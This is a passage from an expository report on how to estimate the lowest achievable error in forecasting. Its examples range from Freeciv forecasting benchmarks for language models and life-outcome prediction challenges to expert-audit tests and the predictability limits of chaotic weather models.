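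Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found more model error in the forecasts of quantities. They scored each model's whole range of estimates, not just its best guess. At 30 turns the more capable models were more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy over 28 models. At 210 turns they were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.42. All the models read the same reports, so the lowest achievable error was the same for all of them, and the more capable models' extra error was avoidable. They tended to assume that rapid growth would continue, which made their high estimates far too high when a civilisation collapsed.

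These results give upper limits on the lowest achievable error rather than measuring it, because ForecastBench-Sim continues each game only once and compares the forecast with that one outcome. Lee and colleagues suggest running each game many times with different random numbers as a future improvement. A forecast of 70% could then be compared with how often the event happened across the runs.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, a larger Freeciv benchmark from October 2026, did run the games again. They took 92 saved games, replayed each one eight times with new random numbers, and added one earlier replay to make nine versions of each future. From the spread among these they estimated how well someone could forecast who knew the complete state of the game but not the random numbers to come:

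| Type of forecast | Simple reference | Best model without help | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities (share of the reference's error removed) | 0 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Events (improvement in Brier score) | 0 | 0.025 | 0.11 |

The reference forecast extrapolates the current trend for quantities and uses the base rate for most events. About a third of the trend forecast's error comes from the game's random numbers, so even complete knowledge of the present would not remove that part.

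Part of the gap between the models and the limit comes from missing information. The limit assumes knowledge of everything in the saved game, including the computer players' hidden personalities and attitudes, but the models saw only written reports. The lowest error they could achieve is therefore higher than the one the reruns measure, by an unknown amount. *CivWorldBench* acknowledges this for a version of the test in which the model sees the world from a single civilisation's position. In that version, the best score on quantities fell from 0.37 to 0.22, but the estimated limit stayed at 0.68 because it still came from the complete saved games.

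One comparison in the benchmark partly separates model weakness from unpredictability. The team gave GPT-5.6 Sol a manual on how the game works and tools for calculation, but no further information about the particular world. Its score on quantities rose from 0.27 to 0.37, so the model's weakness caused part of its original error. Its score on events barely changed, and it didn't clearly beat the best unaided models on either measure. The team concludes that the room for improvement lies in the models. The evidence supports this well for guessing the game's hidden rules, where the manual helped a great deal. For ordinary forecasts, missing information could explain much of the remaining error.

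Even rerunning a computer game can give a wrong estimate of the lowest achievable error. Reloading a saved game made the computer players reconsider their form of government, so the reruns differed slightly from the original game. Saving only every tenth turn also missed brief moments when a treasury was empty. The estimated limit on forecasting skill for that event was −0.43, which would mean that forecasts made with complete knowledge were worse than the base rate. When the team recorded every turn, the estimate rose to +0.29.

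Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers can replay a game to see the whole distribution of outcomes, which nobody can do for an election, and that the real world is harder to forecast than the game. An error floor measured in Freeciv is weak evidence for the size of any real-world floor, because the game's rules are fixed, the computer players don't invent new strategies, and the saved file lists everything that can affect the future. The game's randomness also comes from a pseudorandom generator, so the floor would in principle be zero for someone who had both the saved game and the generator's internal state.

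The ranking of forecasters may carry over from *CivWorldBench* to real events. Models that did well on the benchmark also tended to forecast real events well, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.95, although each comparison involved only four to six models. But a model could rank the same in both settings even if the floors were completely different. If the utility built a simulator of its pumps and its engineers programmed in a 90% survival rate for pumps in clean water, replaying it would give a floor of 0.09 for those pumps, regardless of how often the real ones survive.

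## Testing whether the model or its information falls short

The side-by-side pumps gave the utility an estimated floor of 0.17. Suppose its forecasting model, after learning from 1,000 past repairs, has a Brier score of 0.25. The model uses only the repair records, because nobody has linked the water reports to them. The extra 0.08 might come from too few cases, a poor learning method or facts missing from the records. The remedies differ greatly in cost, so the utility has good reason to run some tests before paying for any of them.

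### Training on more cases

A learning curve shows how a model's error on new cases changes with the number of cases it has learned from. To draw one, train the same kind of model on random samples of increasing size and score every version on the same unseen cases. The error often falls roughly as

loss = E + A·n^(−α),

where n is the number of training cases and E is the score at which the curve levels off. A and α describe how far above E the curve starts and how fast it approaches.

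Suppose the utility pools its records with those of other utilities, and its model scores 0.25 with 1,000 repairs, 0.23 with 4,000 and 0.22 with 16,000. Quadrupling the data improved the score by 0.02, and quadrupling it again improved it by 0.01. If the gains keep halving, the remaining ones (0.005, 0.0025 and so on) will add up to 0.01, so E is 0.21. (In the formula, α is ½ and A is about 1.26.) Getting within 0.001 of that limit would take about 1.6 million repairs.

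The utility would also score 0.21 by forecasting 70% for every pump. The repair records therefore seem to contain almost nothing that helps predict survival, and the model has so far done worse than the base rate because it has learned chance patterns in its sample. More records of the same kind will not close the gap between 0.21 and the floor of 0.17, but adding a missing input might. The two pumps in each pair share a site, so the utility should look first for facts about the site, and water quality is the obvious candidate.

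A learning curve can level off above the floor even when no input is missing, because its limit includes any error that the learning method would keep however many cases it was trained on. For example, the error of a model that adds up the separate effects of a pump's age and depth will level off too high if survival depends on the combination. An easy check is to draw the curve again with a more flexible method. If the new curve levels off lower, the old method caused part of the remaining error.

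Extrapolated limits are also fragile. With three scores, each from four times as many cases as the one before, the formula gives

E = (L₁L₃ − L₂²) / (L₁ + L₃ − 2L₂).

Keeping the first two scores at 0.25 and 0.23 and changing only the last gives these limits:

| Score with 16,000 repairs | Estimated limit |
|---|---|
| 0.222 | 0.217 |
| 0.220 | 0.210 |
| 0.218 | 0.200 |
| 0.215 | 0.170 |
| 0.210 | None |

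So a difference of 0.005 in one score would lead the utility to the opposite conclusion, that more repair records alone could bring the model down to 0.17. (Even then, getting within 0.01 of that limit would take more than 20 million repairs.) A test on 1,000 unseen pumps has a standard error of about 0.006. Scoring every version on the same pumps cancels some of that error, but probably not enough. The utility should repeat the exercise with different random samples and report a range for E. It can also leave out the score from the largest sample and check whether it can be predicted from the smaller ones.

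All this assumes that the formula fits. Yan and Rahal expect performance to improve as relevant information accumulates, but not necessarily smoothly, and say the curve's shape varies with the outcome, the algorithm and the inputs. A model might learn little until it has enough cases to detect some combination of facts, and then improve quickly. The extra cases may also differ from the ones the utility wants to forecast, because they are older or come from another region, and the curve would then flatten for reasons other than chance.

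If a model's error is still falling steeply as training data is added, its present score is not the limit. If the error has leveled off, that is a good reason to stop collecting more of the same data for that model, but it doesn't show that the task is unpredictable.

### Comparing unlike models

If models that work in very different ways all stop at the same score, something other than the method may be limiting them. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a large test of this kind, the Fragile Families Challenge. The Challenge used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed mothers, fathers, teachers and eventually the children, tested the children's vocabulary and reading, and observed their homes. Over 750 journal articles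 had used the data.

By 2017 the study had collected a new round of data at age 15, but outside researchers had not seen it. The organisers gave participants the earlier data on 4,242 families and the age-15 outcomes for half of them, and asked them to predict the outcomes for the rest. During the contest, a public leaderboard scored predictions for an eighth of the families, and the organisers kept the remaining three-eighths for the final scoring. This design makes it hard to attribute a poor result to one team's choices or a good result to a model having memorised the answers.

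The 160 teams used many methods to predict six outcomes: the child's school grades and grit (perseverance), whether the family was evicted, its material hardship, and whether the main carer lost a job or took part in job training. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four. A simple regression with four inputs did almost as well as the best entries and beat many of the others. Its inputs were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and an age-9 measure of the outcome or something close to it.

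The teams also made similar predictions. For every outcome, the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. Averaging entries helped little, and error size depended much more on the family than on the method.

Most of this apparent evidence of an error floor would appear in any task where models find little useful information. Two forecasters who ignore the water reports and give every pump 70% agree perfectly, yet both score 0.04 above the floor. It is also unsurprising that everyone missed the same families, because any two cautious methods will have their largest errors on the families who were evicted. About 6% of the families in the training data were evicted, and a forecaster who gives every family a 6% chance of eviction has a squared error of 0.88 for each evicted family and less than 0.004 for each of the others.

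All the teams also trained their models on the same 2,121 children, so a shortage of cases would have limited every team. The Challenge shows that changing the method was unlikely to help much with those data, but not how much of the remaining error was avoidable. Salganik and colleagues limit their conclusion to six outcomes, one study and one group of people.

*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* points out that R² values are hard to compare across the outcomes because evictions were much rarer than job losses (21%) or job training (23%). An R² of 0.05 corresponds to an improvement in Brier score of about 0.003 for evictions and about 0.009 for job training.

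Models can also share a blind spot. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, studied eight leading models for reading chest X-rays, all trained on the same 224,316 images. The task was to spot a partly or fully collapsed lung in 500 new X-rays. Overall, the models did about as well as three radiologists. All eight models answered yes on 148 of the X-rays. The radiologists, who saw only the same images, cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the patients in this group who did not have the condition.

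The radiologists were not more accurate on these patients, however. The published rates correspond to 106 patients with the condition and 42 without it. By always answering yes, the models were right 106 times. The radiologists were right 107, 97 and 107 times, because they also missed some real cases. Their opinions were still useful. When the first radiologist said yes, 79% of the patients had the condition, and when that radiologist said no, 49% did. Using those two rates instead of the group's average of 72% would lower the Brier score from 0.203 to 0.187. (This slightly flatters the radiologist, since the rates come from the same patients.)

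So the eight models' agreement did not mean they had reached the lowest possible error, at least for their yes-or-no answers. Their underlying probabilities might have separated some of these patients. Also, a majority vote of five other radiologists determined the correct answers, so part of the human advantage may come from a habit that radiologists share.

People and a model can also get similar scores when both could do better. In *Prognostic predictions in psychosis*, psychiatrists and a machine-learning model predicted which patients' symptoms would go into remission. Both were barely better than chance at ranking the patients, and both had a Brier score of 0.28, where lower is better. Answering 50% for every patient would have scored 0.25, so at least 0.03 of the error was avoidable. Similar scores for AI systems and people who forecast world events therefore do not prove that the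 forecasts are near the limit of how predictable those events are.

If one model clearly beats the rest on fresh cases, the others had model error. If none does, the next step is to change something the models share, such as the inputs, the training cases or the way people labelled the outcomes.

### Looking for patterns in the errors

A model's errors may show which input is missing. An evaluator can subtract the forecast from the outcome for each unseen case, then average these differences within groups. If the utility forecasts 70% for every pump, the average difference is +0.2 in clean water and −0.2 in gritty water. If a model used the water reports well, the average difference would be near zero in both groups.

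The averages must keep the errors' signs, because squared errors differ between groups even for a perfect forecaster, who would score 0.09 on the clean-water pumps and 0.25 on the gritty ones. The groups must also be based on facts available at the time of the forecast. Sorting families by whether they were later evicted will always produce a striking pattern, but one that no forecaster could have used. A utility that checks 100 irrelevant facts should expect about five to look related to the errors at the usual 5% level, so it should confirm any pattern on new pumps.

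Checking recorded facts in this way cannot reveal a fact that nobody recorded. To find one, someone has to examine the cases directly. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) did this for school grades in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, the published version of the interview study. They considered only children whose outcomes the best entry had not learned from, so its errors on them were genuine prediction errors. According to the appendix to the earlier version by Lundberg and colleagues, the team divided the children in each of three cities into three groups by predicted grades. From each group, it chose the child who most exceeded the prediction, the child who fell furthest below it, and three others at random. The team interviewed 40 of the 45 selected families, conducting 114 interviews with 73 people.

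The causes the team found call for different remedies. A forecaster can account for later events only by forecasting again after they happen or by forecasting over a shorter period. The next survey could add missing questions and offer more answer choices where the existing ones are too coarse.

Some of the missing facts would be hard to ask about in any survey, because the questions would be irrelevant to nearly every other child. For example, a wealthy family from another state had mentored one young person, and a landlord had built a basement gym for another, who loved fitness. The study cannot show how much of the total error came from each cause, because the team deliberately chose unusual cases.

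Lundberg and colleagues expect most predictions of this kind from long-running surveys to be poor. The possible exceptions they suggest are outcomes that a person's own past predicts well and forecasts over very short periods, such as a day.

### Adding new kinds of input

The direct way to test a candidate for the missing input is to add it, retrain the model and score it on unseen cases. If the utility links the water reports to the repair records and the score falls from 0.22 to near 0.17, the missing information was the main problem. If the score doesn't improve, the input may be useless, or the model may have too few cases to learn how to use it. For comparison, the utility can train another copy of the model with the water reports shuffled at random among the pumps, which shows how much an equally complicated but useless input harms the score.

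Rosenthal and Sabuncu (2025) see new kinds of measurement as the way past the current limits of medical prediction in *Artificial intelligence and the limits of predictability in medicine*. For example, genetic profiling of the different groups of cells within a tumour can improve forecasts of how the cancer will develop. They also complain that medicine has few tools for measuring these limits.

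Near-perfect results deserve suspicion because a new input sometimes contains the answer. If the utility's records include the number of visits to each pump over the following year, that number will greatly improve a model's predictions, but nobody has it on the day of the forecast. A score well below the floor from the matched pumps would be a reason to look for this kind of leak before trusting the result.

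Since the Challenge, researchers have tried to predict people's lives from new sources of data. Yan and Rahal write that administrative records and children's autobiographical essays were beginning to allow high accuracy. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* used childhood essays by people born in Britain in 1958. The result in its title is a good example of a new kind of input improving predictions, but it comes from a single generation in one country and concerns outcomes that writing is well suited to predict. A child's essay directly shows some of the child's cognitive ability, but it contains little information about later events, such as an employer closing twenty years afterward.

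The results for births are less encouraging. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026) reports on PreFer, an international challenge to predict who in the Netherlands would have a child within three years. Participants had administrative records for the whole population and a high-quality survey covering many known predictors. The Fragile Families Challenge mainly lacked cases, and administrative records supply far more of them than a survey can. Births remained hard to predict, so a shortage of cases probably doesn't explain most of the difficulty. The results still don't establish the lowest error any model could reach. Some of the error must come from events after the forecast, such as the start or end of a relationship, and some may come from facts that neither source recorded.

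*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (October 2026) makes it less likely that the six outcomes in the Challenge were unusually hard to predict. It kept the data source and scoring the same and changed only the outcome, training thousands of models for each one and millions in all. The predictions were poor for hundreds of outcomes. But every model learned from the same survey, so the objection about shared information applies here too, and training more models would not answer it.

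Language models offer another way to get more from existing surveys. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) turned each event in a person's survey history into a short written record and trained a language model with 24 billion parameters on these records. The model had already learned a great deal from general text about how lives tend to go, which may make up for the small number of people in most surveys. That could bring prediction error closer to the floor for the survey's questions. It would not lower that floor, because the model cannot infer from general knowledge about families that one particular landlord built a gym.

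The newer work has therefore lowered the prediction error achievable in practice for some outcomes, most clearly where a new input measures a lasting trait. It shows no comparable progress on events such as births. None of these studies establishes how low the error could eventually go.

### Checking whether experts know more than the file

A person may have information that the model lacks, as when a mechanic listening to a pump notices something that the records leave out. Comparing the mechanic's accuracy with the model's is a poor test for this. People can have useful extra information and still forecast worse than a simple formula, because they weigh the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently.

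Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a test that avoids this problem:

1. Pair up cases that look identical in the file, and calculate the expert's total error over all the pairs.
2. In each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two forecasts, leaving the outcomes where they are. Calculate the total error again.
3. Repeat the swapping many times, and count how often the error is as low as the expert's real one.

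If the expert knows nothing beyond the file, swapping the forecasts makes no difference on average. If the real forecasts beat nearly all the swapped versions, the expert must be using information that the file lacks. Skill with the recorded facts couldn't produce this result, because those facts are the same for both cases in a pair.

With yes-or-no forecasts, the only pairs that matter are those in which both the expert's answers and the outcomes differed. Suppose the utility has 40 such pairs of pumps, and the mechanic picked the pump that survived in 30 of them. Someone with no extra information would do that well about once in 900 tries.

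Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to an emergency department with bleeding in the stomach or intestines. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, rates the risk from nine facts, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin level. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days. About 42% of the patients met at least one of these criteria.

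| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted among those who needed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

On these figures the formula looks at least as good as the doctors, although the rule with the most correct decisions is not the best one, because it would also send home more than a quarter of the patients who needed admission. The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair made the result worse in 42 pairs, better in 2, and no different in the rest. If the doctors had known only the nine facts, the probability of a split at least that lopsided in their favour would have been less than one in ten billion.

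The doctors therefore seem to have known something that the formula leaves out, but this doesn't mean they should make the decision alone. The extra fact might be easy to record. Alur and colleagues give the example of blood-thinning drugs, which make severe bleeding more likely and are not among the nine facts. If the doctors noticed which patients took these drugs, a hospital could add that fact to the formula.

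The outcomes are also in some doubt, because admitting a patient may itself make an urgent procedure more likely, which would make the doctors look better informed than they are. Alur and colleagues reply that they could see which discharged patients returned, and that a different specialist usually decides on the procedure. This reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it, since a patient already in the hospital is easier to treat.

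A negative result is weaker evidence. The expert may know nothing beyond what is in the file, or there may be too few pairs to detect the extra knowledge. With 100 pairs of patients instead of 1,000, the same test gave a p-value of 0.061, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Identical pairs also become rare when the file holds many facts. If the paired cases are only similar, the expert can tell them apart using recorded differences, and the test would mistake that skill for information missing from the file.

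To get around the shortage of identical pairs, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, group together cases that a chosen family of models cannot tell apart. Within such a group, no model in the family makes predictions that have more than a negligible covariance with the outcome. If the expert's forecast does covary with it, a simple regression on that forecast lowers the squared error within the group by

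Cov(outcome, forecast)² / Var(forecast).

A forecast between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most ¼, so the improvement is at least four times the squared covariance. This test is easier to run than exact matching but supports a weaker conclusion, because an expert who passes it may have extra information or may just be using the recorded facts in a way that this family of models can't.

The researchers sorted the bleeding patients into seven groups, using decision trees with at most three questions in a row. These groups replaced 669 mostly tiny sets of identical patients. The doctors' decisions still helped to predict outcomes within the groups. But when the researchers added those decisions to the forecasts for 724 new patients, the average squared error fell only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not statistically significant. The doctors probably did have extra information, but on average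 it improved predictions very little. It may help more for particular kinds of patient.

Experts' extra information can also come from inputs that a newer model could use. In another test from *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, people looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. An algorithm that used 33 facts about each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72% of the time, and the best set of human guessers was right 67% of the time. The guesses still contained information that the algorithm's predictions lacked. In a case like this, the first thing to try is a model that takes the photograph itself as input.

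The test becomes harder to interpret when experts act on what they know. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted it to advisers at Georgia State University, who worked with an algorithm that flagged students at risk. The advisers chose from 20 kinds of help, such as correcting a timetable or suggesting that a student talk to an instructor. Five kinds were related to students' later grades or persistence, even after allowing for the facts available to an algorithm. The advisers' notes mention money troubles, career goals and personal circumstances, which may explain the link. But the link could also appear because the advice worked no matter who received it. Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone cannot show that advisers chose the right students, so passing the test is necessary for this kind of expertise but not sufficient.

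People who have information the model lacks may also fail to combine it well with the model's forecast. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measured how much of the useful information in a task was contained in participants' decisions. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of it, and people's unaided decisions about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions contained only about 30%, less than half of what they would have contained if people had copied the AI. The utility might therefore do better to record what the mechanic hears and give it to the model as another input than to show the mechanic the model's forecast and ask for a final decision.

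## How far ahead chaotic systems can be predicted

Some systems are hard to predict even when the forecaster knows their rules and has measured everything that matters. The weather is the best-studied case. Meteorologists have tried since the 1960s to work out how far ahead anyone could forecast it, and AI weather models have recently reopened the question.

### How small errors grow

One simple deterministic rule repeatedly multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by ten and drops the digit before the decimal point. Starting from 0.314159, the next values are 0.14159 and 0.4159. Someone who knows the starting number to six decimal places knows only one digit of the value after five steps and none after six, when the true value could be anything between 0 and 1. Measuring the starting number ten times more precisely adds one known digit, which extends the prediction by one step.

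In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until they dominate its later behavior, even when its rules are fixed. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1975) reasoned that if observations can't show which of several similar states is the true one, there is no basis for saying which of the later states will follow.

While an error is small, it usually grows at a roughly constant rate λ, known as the Lyapunov exponent. An initial error e₀ becomes e₀·exp(λt) after time t, and the forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerance a. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

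t ≈ (1/λ) · ln(a/e₀).

Suppose errors double every two days, and a forecast is useful until the starting error has grown 64-fold. That takes six doublings, or 12 days. If the starting error is ten times smaller, it can grow 640-fold before the forecast stops being useful, but this adds only 6.6 days. A useful 30-day forecast would need a starting error 512 times smaller than the original.

The tolerance is partly a matter of choice, but its natural upper limit is the error of always forecasting the long-run average. The horizon also depends on what is being forecast. Kieu (2024) notes in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* that the familiar two-week figure refers to large pressure patterns several kilometres up. The range is one or two days for local rain and one to three days for the strength of a mature tropical cyclone.

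The formula assumes that the forecaster's model has exactly the right rules. A model with slightly wrong rules adds new errors at every step, so its forecasts fail sooner, however accurately the starting state was measured.

### Lorenz's finite limit

By this formula, better measurements always extend the forecast, though each extra day is harder to gain than the last. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that some fluids are less predictable than the formula implies, and that no observer could tell them from systems with real randomness, even though they follow fixed rules.

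Small eddies change faster than large ones, so an error in a cloud spoils the forecast of the surrounding storm within hours. The error in the storm then spreads to the weather system around it. Measuring finer detail delays this spread, but each further improvement in detail adds less delay than the one before.

In ordinary turbulence, measuring smaller and smaller patterns extends a forecast only up to a limit. Suppose errors in patterns half the size of the largest take five days to spoil the forecast of the largest. In a standard approximation, the time an error takes to spread from patterns of one size to patterns twice as large is proportional to 1/√(k³E(k)), where k is the number of the smaller patterns that fit into a fixed distance and E(k) is the energy they carry. In ordinary turbulence E(k) falls as k^(−5/3), so each halving of size cuts the time to 63% of what it was. The delays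 are then 5 days, 3.1 days, 2 days and so on, which add up to 13.5 days. Measuring five levels of detail gives 12.2 of those days, and perfect knowledge of everything smaller would add only 1.3.

If the energy falls as k^(−3) instead, the delay is the same at every size and the total has no limit. The atmosphere seems to combine the two cases, with a steep spectrum for patterns larger than about 400 kilometres and a shallower one below that. The larger patterns add a fixed number of equal delays and the smaller ones add a shrinking series, so the total is still finite.

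This argument depends on simplified turbulence, and the simplifications have drawn objections. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main one is that Lorenz used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for the −5/3 spectrum at the scale of weather systems. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) reports that in another idealised fluid, interactions among a great many small motions made the large ones more predictable, not less. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied simulations of two winter storms and concluded that errors already in the large patterns may often limit regional forecasts more than errors spreading up from the smallest scales. So the case for a finite limit in the real atmosphere rests mainly on full weather models.

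### Where the two-week limit came from

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, though people often credit Lorenz. Errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, and extrapolating from that rate gave a limit of about two weeks, in which errors grow about sevenfold. Lorenz's 1969 turbulence model gave a similar limit for a different reason.

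Most later estimates, as Lorenz (1982) explained, come from running a model from two or more similar starting states and timing how long the runs take to drift apart. The prediction horizon is roughly how long it takes for the runs to differ as much as two randomly chosen days would.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, used the 9-kilometre model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) to estimate how far ahead weather outside the tropics can be predicted. They ran ten 20-day simulations from each of six dates, first with realistic errors in the starting state and then with errors a tenth as large. They also ran one pair of forecasts on an American model with a 3-kilometre grid. Forecasts of daily weather outside the tropics were useful up to about ten days ahead, compared with seven days three decades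 earlier. Reducing the starting errors to a tenth of their size added at most five more days.

One case was a cold spell in northern Europe in January 2016, which the ordinary 15-day forecast missed. A second run, with a tiny change to its starting state, also missed it and forecast extreme cold across most of the United States, where the weather was normal or slightly warm. The two forecasts differed from each other about as much as the ordinary one differed from reality.

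Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh questioned the study's method and experiments. *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020) gives the result as an upper limit of five more days, given a nearly perfect model. That condition matters because an experiment in which a model forecasts itself measures how sensitive the model is, and it measures the atmosphere's limit only if the two have the same sensitivity.

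### Fitting the start to weather that has already happened

Vonich and Hakim took another route. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind that steps the world's weather forward six hours at a time. It learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Vonich and Hakim looked for the starting state that would have given the best forecast:

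1. Run GraphCast from the ERA5 state, and compare each step with the weather that followed.
2. Calculate how a small change to each number in the starting state would alter the total error.
3. Adjust the start to lower the error, and run the forecast again, up to 100 times.
4. Extend the period to match by three days and repeat, going from 2 days to 14.

They did this for 732 starting times, two a day throughout 2020, which was not in GraphCast's training data. At ten days, the squared error was on average 86% lower than in ordinary GraphCast forecasts, with reductions ranging from 77% to 91%. For 61 of the starting times, they matched the weather for 32 days, using more precise arithmetic. Those forecasts of large pressure patterns were useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard (a correlation of 0.6 with the actual departures from normal) and still had some skill at 33 days.

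The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the starting state. On average, they strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. ERA5 probably makes this circulation too weak, judging by weather-balloon measurements. But adding the average adjustment to every starting state lowered the forecast error by only 1–2%. Nearly all the benefit came from changes specific to each date, and finding those required knowing the later weather.

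No forecaster has that knowledge on the day, so no one could have issued the 33-day forecast at the time. Vonich and Hakim accept this and say that finding such starting states in real time remains an open problem. They claim that these states exist and that a model started from one can follow the real atmosphere for a month. They take this as a sign that the atmosphere's large patterns are predictable at least that far ahead.

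Using hindsight to adjust the starting state weakens even that claim. The starting state contains about 10.8 million adjustable numbers, and in a chaotic model small changes to them have large effects two weeks later. This sensitivity makes ordinary forecasts fail, but it also makes it easier to steer the model towards a known outcome.

Vonich and Hakim fitted some forecasts to only the first 14 days of weather, so the later days provide a partial check. These forecasts remained more accurate than ordinary ones until about day 30. But the fitting had already brought the model close to the real weather on day 14, so its forecast for day 24 was much like an ordinary ten-day forecast started that day. Errors after day 14 grew at about the rate seen early in an ordinary forecast.

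The adjusted starts may also improve forecasts by offsetting GraphCast's own errors, in which case they would help a model with different errors less, or even make its forecasts worse. To test this, Vonich and Hakim gave them to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. Its average improvement peaked at 21% on day four, when GraphCast's was 62%, and some of its forecasts got worse. Part of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather uses a finer grid and takes in only some of the adjusted numbers. Even so, much of the original gain seems to have been specific to GraphCast.

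A follow-up makes the problem clearer. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 dates in 2017. This worked almost as well:

| What they adjusted | Reduction in error over ten days |
|---|---|
| The starting state | 79% |
| The model | 76% |
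| Both | 80% |
| The model, afresh for each day of the forecast | 87% |

The size of an improvement therefore can't show whether the original error came from the starting state or the model. To separate the two, Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. With this restriction, the new starting states lowered GraphCast's error in large pressure patterns by 31% instead of 79%, and Pangu-Weather's by 21% instead of 14%. The improvement that both models share is the best candidate for a real correction to the starting state, but it could still partly compensate for faults the models have in common, since both learned from ERA5.

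Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that the 30-day result points to a longer natural limit, because they can't separate meaningful correction from overfitting. The two-week limit could still be wrong, but this experiment is weak evidence against it.

### Whether AI weather models are as sensitive as the weather

GraphCast's ability to follow the weather for a month is weak evidence about the atmosphere's predictability if the model responds unrealistically to small errors. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, had already found such a fault in Pangu-Weather. They used "butterfly effect" to mean Lorenz's finite limit of predictability, in which the tiniest errors grow fastest. Pangu-Weather responded much as physics-based models do to initial errors as large as today's. But tiny errors grew far too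 slowly, so an experiment with that model alone would have suggested that the weather has no limit of predictability.

In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) repeated the test with six AI models and the German physics-based model ICON. All the forecasts started from one date with strong storms over North America, and their starting states differed by a thousandth of today's uncertainty about the starting state. In the most detailed version of ICON, the variance among the forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where rain was falling. None of the AI models consistently reproduced this growth.

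Selz and Craig then tried ten sizes of starting error. In ICON, each reduction in the error extended the forecast horizon by less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. It did not level off in Pangu-Weather or in Aurora, another AI model. GraphCast had an apparent limit of 15 to 17 days, but this came from numerical noise in the calculation. Two other models lost their fast early error growth when Selz and Craig moved them from graphics chips to ordinary processors, a change that no property of the atmosphere could explain.

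These models still forecast well because errors in the starting conditions are currently so large that the butterfly effect hardly matters. Selz and Craig estimate that it takes over when the starting uncertainty falls to about a tenth of today's level. Good ten-day forecasts therefore don't prove that a model responds correctly to errors a thousand times smaller than today's.

Newer models have only partly closed the gap. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, errors spread from small patterns to large ones, as they should. The weakness was in reproducing the fast early growth of errors at small scales, although the test was informative mainly for NeuralGCM. Its forecasts began too close together at a scale of about 400 kilometres and failed to spread out. In the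 other three, the spread at that scale was already near its maximum at the start, which left little growth to test.

One likely cause is the training data. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 12 identical networks on records of Lorenz 96, a standard chaotic test system, here with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. The records differed in how much detail they included. A network that learned only from the slow variables, at widely spaced times, had no butterfly effect, and its error growth rate was about an eighth of the true system's. Using that rate in the horizon formula would overestimate the system's prediction limit about eightfold. The network that learned from complete records reproduced the fast growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables had about seven times the error.

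Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that coarse records let a network learn the average effect of small, fast motions without learning how quickly errors in them grow. This could also explain why AI weather models are accurate yet insensitive to small changes in their starting conditions. The version of Pangu-Weather with 24-hour time steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps showed something like a butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less clean than the one with Lorenz 96, because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and can add a little error at each. The one-hour version also produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains.

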